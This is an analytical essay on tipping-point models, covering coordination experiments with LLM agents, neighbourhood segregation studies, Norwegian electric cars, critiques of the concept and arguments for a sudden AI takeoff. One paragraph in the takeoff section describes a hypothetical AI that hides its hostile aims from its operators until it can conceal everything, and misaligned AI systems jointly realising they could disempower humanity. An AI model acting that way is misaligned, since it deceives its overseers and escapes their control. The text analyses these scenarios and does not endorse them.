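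Critics have also suggested that the agents were reproducing something from their training data, which includes published work on coordination games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the experimenters chose a standard game so that they could compare the agents with humans and with theory. It adds that neither the collective bias nor the tipping points follow trivially from an agent's habit of repeating a successful word. The original study also replaced the letters with random strings and reworded the prompt, and groups still developed a bias. Training data could well explain why the agents coordinate at all, but it explains less naturally why one model needs a single committed agent and another needs 16.

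### White flight

Schelling's model of neighbourhoods has had the most thorough field tests, and their results conflict. In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008) tested whether the growth of the white population in American census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people, dropped abruptly once the minority share passed some level, which they let differ from city to city. Their data cover some 36,000 to 40,000 tracts in more than 100 metropolitan areas in each decade from 1970 to 2000.

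A search for the biggest break in a city's data will find one even if the data are random. Card and colleagues guarded against this by locating each city's candidate tipping point in a random two-thirds of its tracts and measuring the size of the break in the remaining third. The candidate points averaged a minority share of about 12 per cent in the 1970s and 14 per cent in the 1990s. In the 1970s, Chicago's was near 5 per cent and Los Angeles's near 15 per cent. White population growth over the decade, measured as a percentage of a tract's initial population, was lower just beyond the tipping point by 12 percentage points in the 1970s, 14 in the 1980s and 7 in the 1990s. These estimates allow for differences in income, unemployment and housing. Cities where white residents had more tolerant racial attitudes tended to have higher tipping points, as the theory predicts.

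Not every city tipped: in Pittsburgh in the 1980s, white population growth changed smoothly with the minority share. In cities that did tip, part of the sudden drop in white population growth came from a fall in housing construction. Past the tipping point, construction of new homes fell sharply while the inflow of minority residents barely changed. This differs from Schelling's chain reaction, which requires minority households to fill the vacancies.

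Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, used the same census database and concluded that Schelling's model largely fails. The white share did fall by at least 50 percentage points between 1970 and 2000 in nearly 10 per cent of his 41,321 tracts, but the pattern of change did not fit the model. In Schelling's model, a neighbourhood whose white share is above the tipping point should stay white or become whiter. Easterly fitted a smooth curve relating each tract's white share in 1970 to its change over the next 30 years. He found that the white share typically fell in mostly white neighbourhoods, including those that began almost entirely white, and fell more there than in mixed ones. When he let the curve's height vary across 202 metropolitan areas, only Johnson City, Tennessee, had a tipping point.

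Much of the disagreement arises because Card and colleagues measured the number of white residents, while Easterly measured their share of the population. In the 1970s, tracts that began with a minority share below 5 per cent added about 25 white residents and 6 minority residents for every 100 people already there. A tract that started out 98 per cent white and grew at those rates would have become 94 per cent white. Its gain in white residents makes it look stable in Card and colleagues' study, but its lower white share makes it evidence against Schelling in Easterly's.

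They also tested different versions of the theory. Easterly tested a version in which the tipping point is an unstable balance, so a neighbourhood should move away from it in either direction. Card and colleagues define it as the minority share beyond which no mixed neighbourhood is stable. Below that share, a neighbourhood can stay mixed, or change gradually as minority demand for its homes rises. In Lamberson and Page's terms, this kind of tipping is contextual, with minority demand as the background condition. In a later paper, Card and his co-authors compared the two versions and found that tipping ran in only one direction, with neighbourhoods below the threshold attracting both white and minority residents.

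Easterly's smooth curve could easily blur a sudden break, particularly since he lets its height vary by city but not the point at which a break occurs. He objects that the other method tests only what happens close to the threshold. A local break is necessary for the classic story but not sufficient, because neighbourhoods might tip from one mixed state to another. In his example, equal thirds of the white population want neighbourhoods that are at least 30, 60 and 90 per cent white. This creates three tipping points, but crossing one moves the neighbourhood only to the next stable mixture.

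The two sets of results are therefore compatible. In many American cities, white population growth dropped sharply once a neighbourhood's minority share passed a fairly low level. But neighbourhoods did not split into nearly all-white and nearly all-minority ones, as the original model predicts, and by Easterly's figures segregation declined between 1970 and 2000. Neither study shows whether a neighbourhood that had tipped would have recovered if the original pressure had eased.

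### Electric cars in Norway

In markets, people often infer a tipping point from a steep sales curve. Norway's electric cars are a common example. Battery-electric models rose from about 3 per cent of new cars sold there in 2012 to 54 per cent in 2020 and 89 per cent in 2024.

A curve like this can arise even if buyers respond only to the price and do not influence one another. Suppose the extra amount buyers would pay for an electric car follows a bell-shaped distribution, and the price gap shrinks steadily by one standard deviation every three years. Sales would then rise from 2 per cent of the market to 16, 50, 84 and 98 per cent over 12 years.

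Norway's government did much to shrink that gap. It exempted electric cars from purchase tax from 1990 and from the 25 per cent value-added tax from 2001, while taxing petrol and diesel cars heavily. Owners also paid lower tolls and could use bus lanes. Meanwhile, the price of batteries fell by around 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024. Some of that fall came from reinforcing feedback, since manufacturers learn to make batteries more cheaply as they make more of them. But that feedback depends on worldwide production, and Norway is a small customer, so for Norwegian buyers the fall in price was mostly an outside influence.

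Other feedback loops do operate within Norway. More electric cars make charging stations more profitable, which leads to more stations and makes the cars more practical. Drivers also learn from neighbours that the cars work in a Norwegian winter. These effects probably sped up adoption, but the sales curve alone cannot show by how much, or whether there was a critical mass beyond which sales would have kept rising without the tax breaks.

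Withdrawing the support would test whether electric car adoption can sustain itself. Norway has done so only in part. From 2023 it charged value-added tax on the portion of an electric car's price above 500,000 kroner, but it kept the full exemption for cheaper models and the heavy taxes on petrol cars. The electric share of sales kept rising. Germany went further and abruptly ended its purchase subsidy in December 2023, when electric cars were 18 per cent of new sales. Electric car registrations fell by about 27 per cent the next year. Some buyers had probably brought their purchases forward, so the drop exaggerates the effect. Still, Germany had evidently not reached a point where adoption could continue regardless of the subsidy. Norway may have reached that point by now, but it has not withdrawn enough support to test this.

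### Why the numbers do not travel

The game experiments are good evidence that critical masses exist, because the experimenters could change the size of the minority while keeping everything else the same. The city data are also consistent with thresholds, but are more open to dispute. The car market shows that large changes can happen without a threshold.

The critical share varies with the conditions. Centola and colleagues got a different share by changing how much a player remembers, and in Andreoni and colleagues' model it changes with the payoffs. Ashery and colleagues got anything from zero to two-thirds by changing which language model played. The earlier work they survey shows a similar spread among people, with estimates of 30 to 40 per cent for gender conventions in corporate leadership and as little as 0.3 per cent for some linguistic and social changes. To say where a new case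 would tip, one would have to measure what people gain by moving first, whom they watch, and how firmly they hold to what they already do. Without those measurements, applying the figure of 25 per cent from a game about naming faces is little better than a guess.

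## What do critics say against tipping-point models, and what is the reply?

Some critics go beyond doubting the 25 per cent figure and argue that "tipping point" has come to mean so many things that scientists should use it far more sparingly. Most of this debate has taken place in climate research, where writers apply the term both to physical systems such as ice sheets and to social changes that might cut emissions.

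### One label for many kinds of change

Researchers have applied the label "tipping point" to the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic overturning circulation (the currents that carry warm water north), but also to social cohesion, clean-energy prices and food waste. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) doubt that a framework applied so broadly offers much insight into any of these.

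Even the standard climate examples differ. The loss of an ice sheet is self-amplifying and irreversible, but not abrupt on a human timescale. Arctic summer sea ice, the first climate tipping point proposed by scientists, shrinks in proportion to warming and seems to be neither self-amplifying nor irreversible. With the Atlantic circulation, the difficulty is the threshold, which a recent review put between 1.4 and 8 °C of warming. The wide range might only mean that nobody has located the threshold yet. But in some climate models, runs with identical greenhouse gas levels sometimes end in collapse and sometimes don't, so no single temperature separates the two outcomes.

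Definitions vary just as much. *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 71 papers from across the sciences and found 23 distinct features used to define a tipping point. No discipline had a clear definition of its own. Eleven of the papers, none from the social sciences, applied bifurcation theory, the mathematics of how a gradual change in conditions can create or remove a system's stable states. According to Milkoreit and colleagues, social scientists tend to use "tipping point" as a metaphor.

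This criticism is a little unfair to the social scientists. One of the supposed metaphors comes from a footnote in Card, Mas and Rothstein's study of American neighbourhoods, but the tipping point in that study is a bifurcation in the mathematical sense. Granovetter's riot model also has a bifurcation, which occurs when the stable and unstable resting points merge and disappear.

The complaint about overuse is stronger. Milkoreit's later paper *Social tipping points everywhere?* is devoted to it. Özden (2024), in *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, cites a review which found that 47 per cent of papers mentioning social tipping points came out in 2020 and 2021. He also describes how the result of the face-naming game reached the press, where the columnist George Monbiot presented a threshold of roughly 25 per cent as grounds for hope that the whole economic and political system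 could be changed. Hodbod, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024), in *Principles for a Case Study Approach to Social Tipping Points*, concluded that the literature still lacked convincing case studies of social tipping, mostly because researchers had no good method for identifying it in data.

*Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, by Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), is the most direct reply. Their co-authors include Timothy Lenton, who did much to bring the term into climate science, and Milkoreit herself. They keep the term but reserve it for changes that combine self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. The feedback must be strong enough that one unit of change leads to at least one more, as with a slope above 1 in Granovetter's model. Persistence is close to hysteresis, but it allows for people restoring the system, as engineers do after a power grid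 collapses.

Smartphones fail this test. Their spread involved network effects and lock-in, but no sharp threshold.

Abrams and colleagues concede that a single number for the threshold is usually wrong. Under some combinations of temperature, rainfall and fire, the Amazon might survive the loss of half its trees, and under others it might collapse after losing a fifth. The threshold then depends on all these conditions together, so people who look for one critical level of deforestation will get different answers in different climates. This reasonably explains why estimates disagree, but it also makes a predicted threshold harder to refute, because anyone can say that a forest that survived past it had more favourable conditions. Researchers could test such a prediction only if they stated beforehand how the other conditions move the threshold.

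The criteria are good, but Abrams and colleagues apply them loosely. They list electric cars as an example of tipping and give the S-curve of adoption as evidence for a threshold, but smartphones also spread along an S-curve. The fall in German electric car sales after the purchase subsidy ended is also hard to reconcile with persistence.

The charge of vagueness is fair for much of what people have written about tipping points, but not for the models, because anyone can calculate the threshold in them. Kopp and colleagues recommend describing abruptness, irreversibility and self-amplification separately. They suggest the term "leverage points" for places where a small intervention could achieve a lot, and "potential surprises" for severe outcomes whose likelihood nobody knows. Abrams and colleagues, who want to rate the strength of each property on a spectrum, have come close to the same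 position. The two groups still disagree mostly about whether one term should cover both ice sheets and societies.

### Urgency without a plan

Climate scientists adopted the phrase "tipping point" partly to convey urgency. Kopp and colleagues doubt that it leads people to act, because people respond best to threats that seem certain and close, and climate tipping points seem uncertain and distant. Floods and heatwaves make new laws easier to pass, but a slowing ocean current is hard to recognise even while it is happening.

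They acknowledge that the direct evidence for this is thin. In one survey, the British public knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general and had more doubts about society's ability to respond to them. In an experiment, people received either a gradual account of climate change, an account with tipping points, or no information. The two groups that received an account did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was. This evidence suggests that talk of tipping points neither discourages nor motivates people.

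Critics have a better-supported worry that people mistake a policy target for a physical threshold. Governments negotiated the 1.5 °C warming limit on several grounds, including economic harm and the protection of vulnerable countries. Yet interviews and surveys from 2017 showed that participants in the climate negotiations commonly confused such targets with tipping points. If people expect a catastrophe at 1.5 °C and nothing obvious happens, they may not believe the next warning. They might also support drastic measures, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, to keep warming just below the limit. Kopp and colleagues propose that anyone using tipping points in policy should specify what each government or agency would do if, and only if, it knew that a threshold was near. Some coastal planners can already do this because they include ice-sheet collapse in their high-end projections.

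Abrams and colleagues argue instead that uncertainty about where the threshold lies is a reason to act early, especially if the change would last for millennia. Several moderate pressures can combine to tip a system even when none of them looks dangerous. This argument is sound where researchers have identified a feedback that could drive the change, but without one it would justify precautions against almost anything.

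### Counting only the successes

People usually identify a tipping point after the event. Kopp and colleagues point out that seemingly abrupt changes have often built up over decades through many large and small events, and that crediting the last event hides the role of the earlier ones.

Failed cascades leave little trace. In Granovetter's imaginary city, about half of the crowds produce at most one rioter, and these would go unreported. A historian who collected only full-scale riots would find a first broken window in every case, and might conclude that broken windows cause riots. Studies of successful protest movements have the same weakness. Even if every successful movement had the support of a quarter of the population, we could not infer a threshold without also knowing how many movements reached a quarter and then stalled.

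This objection mostly doesn't apply to experiments. Centola and colleagues reported the groups that kept the old name as well as those that switched, and Card and colleagues, working with census data, reported that Pittsburgh had not tipped. Outside such studies, the defence is weaker. Otto and colleagues (2020), in *Social tipping dynamics for stabilizing Earth’s climate by 2050*, asked experts which parts of society might tip towards lower emissions. For most of the 12 groups of answers, the experts described the threshold only in words, without giving a level that could be used to show that a prediction had failed.

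According to a press release carried by idw, a German science news service, Franziska Mey and her colleagues studied electric cars and solar panels and concluded that researchers can anticipate tipping points in technology by watching the separate elements of a system as well as the whole. But both technologies are well known for having spread. A fair test would also include technologies that looked equally promising early on but failed to spread.

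### Do a few special people start it?

Gladwell's *The Tipping Point* attributed social epidemics partly to a small number of unusually well-connected or persuasive people. Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds tested this idea in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007), using simulations similar to Watts's earlier ones. They defined "influentials" as the 10 per cent of people who influenced the most others, and compared cascades started by an influential with cascades started by an average person.

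Influentials started larger cascades, but under most conditions the advantage was modest. To spread widely, a change mainly needed a critical mass of easily influenced people to pass it on. Watts and Dodds compared this to a forest fire, whose size is not explained by any special qualities of the spark. They found conditions in which influentials mattered a great deal, as Watts had earlier in sparse networks, but regarded these as exceptions.

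Some researchers still hold that the right people must be among the early adopters. Otto and colleagues report the views that a market share of 17 to 20 per cent can be enough for a technology to take over, and that this share has to include trendsetters and other social leaders. Watts and Dodds worked with simulated people, so they cannot rule this out for any particular market, but their result does show that threshold models don't need special individuals. This counts against the popular version of the theory and supports Lamberson and Page's advice to look at the context, because if a crowd is ready to riot, someone will probably start the riot.

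The same mistake can occur with physical systems. Kopp and colleagues recall that the climate scientist James Hansen told a state regulator that the emissions of a single coal plant in Iowa could push ice sheets past a tipping point. This is possible, but if the ice were that close to its threshold, almost any other source of emissions would do the same, and the plant would explain very little about why the ice sheets tipped.

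### People who see the threshold coming

People often read forecasts about their own society and may then try to prevent the predicted change or bring it about, which doesn't happen in an ecosystem such as a lake. Milkoreit and colleagues list strategic behaviour, power and inequality among the reasons social systems are less regular than ecological ones. They also note that the relevant variables are harder to measure. In a fishing village, researchers can track fish stocks and water temperature more easily than the point at which villagers stop thinking of themselves as a fishing community.

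Bank runs show how people can remove a threshold. A depositor who sees a queue outside the bank has a good reason to join it, because the bank cannot repay everyone at once. When a government guarantees the deposits, depositors no longer have that reason, however long the queue is. The feedback remains for deposits that the guarantee does not cover. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, where most of the money on deposit was above the insured limit, tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day.

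Other people benefit from hastening a tip, like the property dealers who made money by tipping buildings in the 1950s. Opposing groups may even agree about a threshold, with one trying to reach it and the other trying to prevent that. In December 2023 the secretary general of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure against fossil fuels might reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences, an outcome many campaigners were hoping for.

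Defenders of the concept have built human agency into it. *Social tipping processes towards climate action* (Winkelmann, Donges and colleagues, 2022) includes agency in its framework, along with the period in which an intervention could still make a difference. Abrams and colleagues rate thresholds in social systems as the weakest of any they consider, because people can move them. This is a fair answer to the claim that tipping-point models treat people as passive, but it also means that a threshold measured this year may not hold next year, particularly if someone publishes it.

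### Warning signs

If systems behave differently as they approach a threshold, observers might get a warning without knowing where the threshold is. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the evidence for such signals in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). The main one is *critical slowing down*, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small shocks because the forces that restore it only just outweigh those that push it away.

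Granovetter's riot shows how this works. Suppose that random events keep adding a few people to the crowd or taking a few away. Close to the stable resting point, each step multiplies the remaining disturbance by the slope of the curve there, s, and then a new shock arrives:

disturbance(t + 1) = s × disturbance(t) + shock.

If the shocks are independent and have variance V, the number of rioters has variance V / (1 − s²), and successive readings have correlation s. Both rise as s approaches 1. The table shows this for a crowd with an average threshold of 25 as the spread of thresholds widens towards the tipping point at about 12.2.

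| Standard deviation of thresholds | Slope, s | Steps for a disturbance to shrink to a tenth | Variance, as a multiple of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 11 | 0.39 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 12.1 | 0.79 | 10 | 2.7 |

Over these rows, the average number of rioters rises only from about one to about five, so someone watching only the average would see little to worry about. But recovery takes more than six times as long in the last row as in the first.

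The signal has serious limits. Most of the slowing comes late, and detecting it takes a long run of regular measurements, which researchers seldom have for a society. Bigger shocks alone also raise the variance. And slowing down precedes only one kind of tip, in which conditions change gradually until a stable state disappears. Abrams and colleagues describe two other kinds that give no such warning. In one, a large random shock knocks a system out of a state that is still stable. In the other, conditions change faster than the system can adapt, though a slower change of the same size would have done no harm. They associate social systems mainly with this last kind, so the best-known warning sign may be least useful for societies.

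Another criticism, from Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), is that researchers who test a warning signal only on historical collapses will tend to overrate it. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems with two stable states under constant conditions, so no threshold was approaching. Chance alone occasionally pushed a system from one state into the other, and the data from just before these switches often showed what looked like warning signs. A system that switches by chance must first have had a run of shocks in the same direction, which can raise both the variance and the correlation between readings.

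The fallacy in the title is to confuse the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true with the chance that the claim is true given the evidence. Suppose 20 of 1,000 lakes are about to tip, and a signal appears in 80 per cent of those 20 and in 10 per cent of the others. The signal correctly flags 16 lakes and wrongly flags 98, so a lake with the signal has only a 14 per cent chance of tipping. That may be enough to justify a closer look at the lake, but it is too low to predict that the lake will tip.

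### Four questions for any claimed tipping point

Abrams and colleagues suggest asking about the feedback, the threshold, the persistence of the change, and whose values make it good or bad. The last question matters for policy but doesn't help decide whether a tipping point exists. A question based on the objection about hindsight could replace it. Norway's electric cars can illustrate all four questions.

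1. **What is the feedback?** A steep curve is not an answer. There has to be a mechanism by which one change causes another, and it has to be strong enough to sustain itself. In Norway, the spread of charging stations is one candidate, but nobody has shown that its effect is strong enough on its own.

2. **What is the threshold variable?** This is the quantity that has to pass a critical level, such as the share of electric cars on the road or their price compared with petrol cars. Someone making the claim should name it, give at least a range for the critical level, and explain which other conditions would move it.

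3. **What is the other state?** It should be clear how the system would behave after tipping and what would hold it there. For Norway, it would be a market that stayed electric without tax breaks.

4. **What would show that there was no tipping point?** If Norway ended its tax advantages and sales fell back in step with the rise in price, that would count against one. So would finding that countries with similar prices and taxes bought electric cars at similar rates, however many were already on their roads.

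## Which arguments for a sudden AI takeoff depend on a threshold?

Most arguments for a sudden takeoff are older than today's AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set out several of them in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson and defended them again in 2021 against Paul Christiano. Christiano thought a gradual takeoff was more likely, although Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

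Christiano's basic case against a sudden takeoff has two steps. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that one will already change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree mainly about the second step. It could fail if there is a threshold, because a system just short of it might achieve very little. Of the five main reasons people have offered to expect such a large difference between similar systems, only the comparison with a nuclear reactor clearly depends on a level at which growth begins to sustain itself.

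### The nuclear pile

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes.

On 2 December 1942, the team withdrew the last control rod in small steps. After each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. Before the final step, Fermi announced that this time it would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000 times, until he shut the pile down. During that rise k, the average number of further fissions each fission caused, was 1.0006. In a nearly identical pile with a k of 0.9994, the radiation would have levelled off again.

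The arithmetic is simple. If k is below 1, one splitting leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

splittings. That is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and about 1,700 when it is 0.9994. When k reaches 1, the sum no longer has a limit. So a nearly critical pile is far from inert, and it gives plenty of warning to anyone who knows what to measure.

Crossing the threshold did not cause an explosion either. With k at 1.0006, the reaction took over 1,100 rounds to double, and each round lasted about a tenth of a second on average because some neutrons emerge late. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that raising k by another 0.65 per cent would have taken the pile past a second threshold, beyond which the reaction no longer needs the late neutrons. How suddenly a self-sustaining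 process takes off therefore depends on how far past the threshold it is and how long each round takes.

Yudkowsky called the comparison between Fermi's nuclear pile and AI inexact. A program cannot gain twice from the same improvement, so someone has to invent a new one each time, whereas every neutron does the same job. A commenter on the essay objected that Fermi had a theory that predicted where the pile would go critical, while Yudkowsky had none for AI. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model the pile, but argues that this is a reason for more caution.

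In Lamberson and Page's terms, a nuclear pile going critical is a contextual tip, like an epidemic taking off when its reproduction number passes 1. It has no hysteresis, because pushing the control rods back in stops the reaction. The comparison shows that a smooth change in a system's ingredients can completely change its behaviour, but only evidence about AI research itself can show whether its multiplication factor is above 1.

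### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky puts the share of DNA that chimpanzees and humans have in common at 95 per cent. Their lineages parted only a few million years ago, yet only humans build reactors. In *Hard takeoff*, another essay from 2008, he took this as a hint, though only a light one, that general intelligence has a critical threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* adds that humans have no special brain module for engineering, and that the main visible difference from chimpanzees is a brain three or four times larger. Astral Codex Ten points out that the number of neurons increased by a similar amount from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, with much less dramatic results.

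Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology. A process can smoothly improve the abilities it selects for while other abilities change abruptly. AI developers try directly to make their systems useful, so they should make the easy improvements that evolution missed. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales jump when it finally sets one up, but few real companies would overlook such an easy gain for long.

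Yudkowsky replied that brains selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be able to design nuclear plants. He concluded that a fairly small change must have brought skill in many areas at once, and that AI developers might come across a similar one. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that simple changes of this kind very probably existed, which narrows the dispute to whether human developers would fail to find them.

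Nobody knows what the change was. Yudkowsky guessed that understanding other minds led to self-understanding, then to language, politics and stronger selection for wit. That would be a reinforcing feedback, but he admitted that fossils can hardly confirm it. *New report* also warns against using the growth of early human brains as a direct measure of how much intelligence extra size adds. Yudkowsky thinks that better wiring made larger brains worth having. Culture may also explain much of the gap, since humans could build on what earlier generations had learned. AI systems start with a written record of that learning, so *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that language or science may not act as a threshold for them.

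The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is still a reason not to rule out a threshold, but it is a single case with a disputed cause. It has also weakened in one respect, because people found many uses for language models well before the models could do everything a person can. If AI just short of human generality were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless.

### The missing piece

Current AI may also lack one component that would make the rest work much better. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests this could be long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a system built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the final system's ability.

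Suppose a project has 20 essential steps, and an AI system always succeeds at 19 of them but manages the other only 5 per cent of the time. It will complete 5 per cent of such projects. A new method that raises its success rate on that step to 95 per cent will also raise its completion rate to 95 per cent, although its performance on the other 19 has not changed.

This example also shows two weaknesses in the argument. First, the success rate rises in proportion to the twentieth skill, so it jumps only if that skill arrives all at once. A crude form of memory would probably come first and bring part of the benefit. Second, until AI has that skill, a person could do the twentieth step, so an AI system that finishes few projects alone could already be doing most of the work.

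Yudkowsky's best example from AI is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which he says broke the trend in Go performance with only a little new technology. The break was smaller than people's surprise suggested. DeepMind estimated that an early version was four or five handicap stones stronger than the programs of four years earlier, with about one stone of that gain coming from more computing power during play.

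Finding the missing piece would produce a one-off jump even if AI didn't improve itself. The argument depends on a tipping point only if the missing piece is what AI needs to do AI research.

### Overhang

An *overhang* is a stock of unused resources, usually computing power or data, that a new method could exploit at once. A comment under *Hard takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that hardware had run so far ahead of AI theory that getting the theory right could suddenly bring high-grade thought up to computer speed. The later the theory arrives, the more hardware there will be to run it. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and the right method arrives ten years after a company could first have afforded to run one human-level system, the company could run 32 of them on the first day on the same budget.

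The obvious objection is that developers would already have used the spare resources for weaker systems. This objection comes up in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Bostrom's book, where one suggested answer is that an AI's ability to use the resources might itself increase suddenly.

Christiano's account of chimpanzees also involves an overhang. Their brains had unused potential for technology because evolution was not selecting for it, which suggests that overhangs are more likely where there is little pressure to use the spare capacity. AI companies now compete for chips, so idle hardware on the scale that Yudkowsky imagined looks less plausible than it did in 2008. Chips busy with other work are a more realistic reserve. In his 2023 research on takeoff, Davidson expected a rapid shift of the world's chips to AI training to play a central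 part in any takeoff that lasted less than a year. An overhang like this could make a jump larger, but something else would have to start the jump, and the effect would end once the spare capacity was in use.

### Abilities that appear abruptly

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities of language models seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their definition, under which an ability is *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. "Larger" can mean more computation, more parameters (the values a model learns in training) or more training data. On tasks that test these abilities, models do no better than chance up to a certain scale, and then do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning among the examples.

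Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rules might create the jumps. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and a model earns a point only if it gets all ten right. Its score is then its accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps correct | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

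Someone who saw only the lower row would think the ability had appeared from almost nothing, although the model had been improving steadily. A pass mark makes the apparent jump sharper. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model's underlying score is z = a log s + b, where s is its scale. If a benchmark records a pass only when z exceeds a fixed mark, the recorded result goes from 0 to 1 at a single scale.

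Later work supports this explanation for some abilities but not all. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that more continuous scores removed the jump for some abilities in the original paper. But *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that abilities appeared once a model's training loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) fell to a certain level. Continuous scores did not remove this effect. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganisation inside the model. This is reasonable evidence that a small model can change abruptly, but the result may not hold for large ones.

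Du and colleagues call their critical loss a "tipping point". It is a threshold, but they don't describe any feedback in which gaining an ability makes the loss fall faster.

A jump created by the scoring rule can still matter for takeoff. Someone who needs all ten steps done correctly may get little value from nine, so the lower row of the table can be the better guide to a model's usefulness. But Schaeffer and colleagues show that a forecaster who tracks accuracy on single steps may be able to predict the change.

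### A slightly worse system first

Christiano's objection, which applies to all five arguments, is that a crude version of the missing piece would come before the good one, and an AI that is mediocre at improving AI would come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky answers that having most of the technology often produces very little of the effect. He asks where to find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. Astral Codex Ten illustrates his view with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely the year it goes from 66 to 200, although the rate of progress is the same.

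Yudkowsky also describes a threshold in what an AI would choose to do. An AI that wanted to act against its operators, but could conceal only 95 per cent of its activity, would do best to wait until it was sure of concealing everything. This resembles Kuran's model of revolutions, in which people hide their opposition until it is safe to show it. Davidson likewise thought that the impact of misaligned AI systems could rise very suddenly when they first realised together that they could disempower humanity. This is a real threshold and does not require a jump in ability, but it does require AI systems that have hostile aims and can hide them.

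A related objection is that people will do the tasks AI can't. If AI can do only 5 of the 100 tasks in some kind of research, people do the other 95. Later AI does 15 and people do 85. The work speeds up as AI does more of it, with no moment when AI suddenly takes over.

A simple formula tests how gradual this would be. Suppose AI does a share f of the work and takes no time over it. If the whole job used to take one year, people now need 1 − f of a year for the rest, so the work goes

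1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. Computer scientists know the general version of this rule as Amdahl's law. The bottom row of the table drops the assumption that automated work takes no time, and lets AI work ten times as fast as people.

| Share automated | 0% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed if automated work takes no time | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Speed if AI is ten times as fast as people | 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

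In the middle row, automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, while going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by ten. If the share automated rose from zero by ten points a year, the speed would take five years to double for the first time, but it would double in the ninth year alone. People in the field could easily experience this as sudden, even though the curve has no threshold.

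The formula for a pile below its critical point has the same form, but f and k measure different things. A chain reaction grows without help once k passes 1, whereas people have no tasks left when f reaches 1, and the speed of the work then depends on how fast the AI is. This is why the bottom row never exceeds ten. The objection is therefore a good one against an abrupt handover, but it does not rule out a very steep rise if AI is very fast and also learns to do the last few tasks.

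### How often technologies jump

In this debate, Yudkowsky chose Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers as examples, while Christiano chose chess programs, computers and ships. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to count jumps more systematically.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity has been growing by two units a year, and then rises by 200 units in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump counts as 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

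Of 38 trends examined in about 21 areas of technology, 20 had at least one jump of ten years of progress or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. In total, 63 events caused 88 jumps of at least ten years, and ten of these events caused large and robust jumps.

AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 32 per cent of the trends it studied, but that share is probably much too high for technology in general. It deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and describes its results as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from 50 technologies and judged that 12 had shown big discontinuities. It guessed that a third of these would prove large and robust on closer study, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, and suspected that even this was too high.

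Of the ten events, only nuclear weapons work by a self-sustaining reaction. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that in about a thousand years before nuclear weapons, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from half to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. They were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power, so even this jump depends on the measure used.

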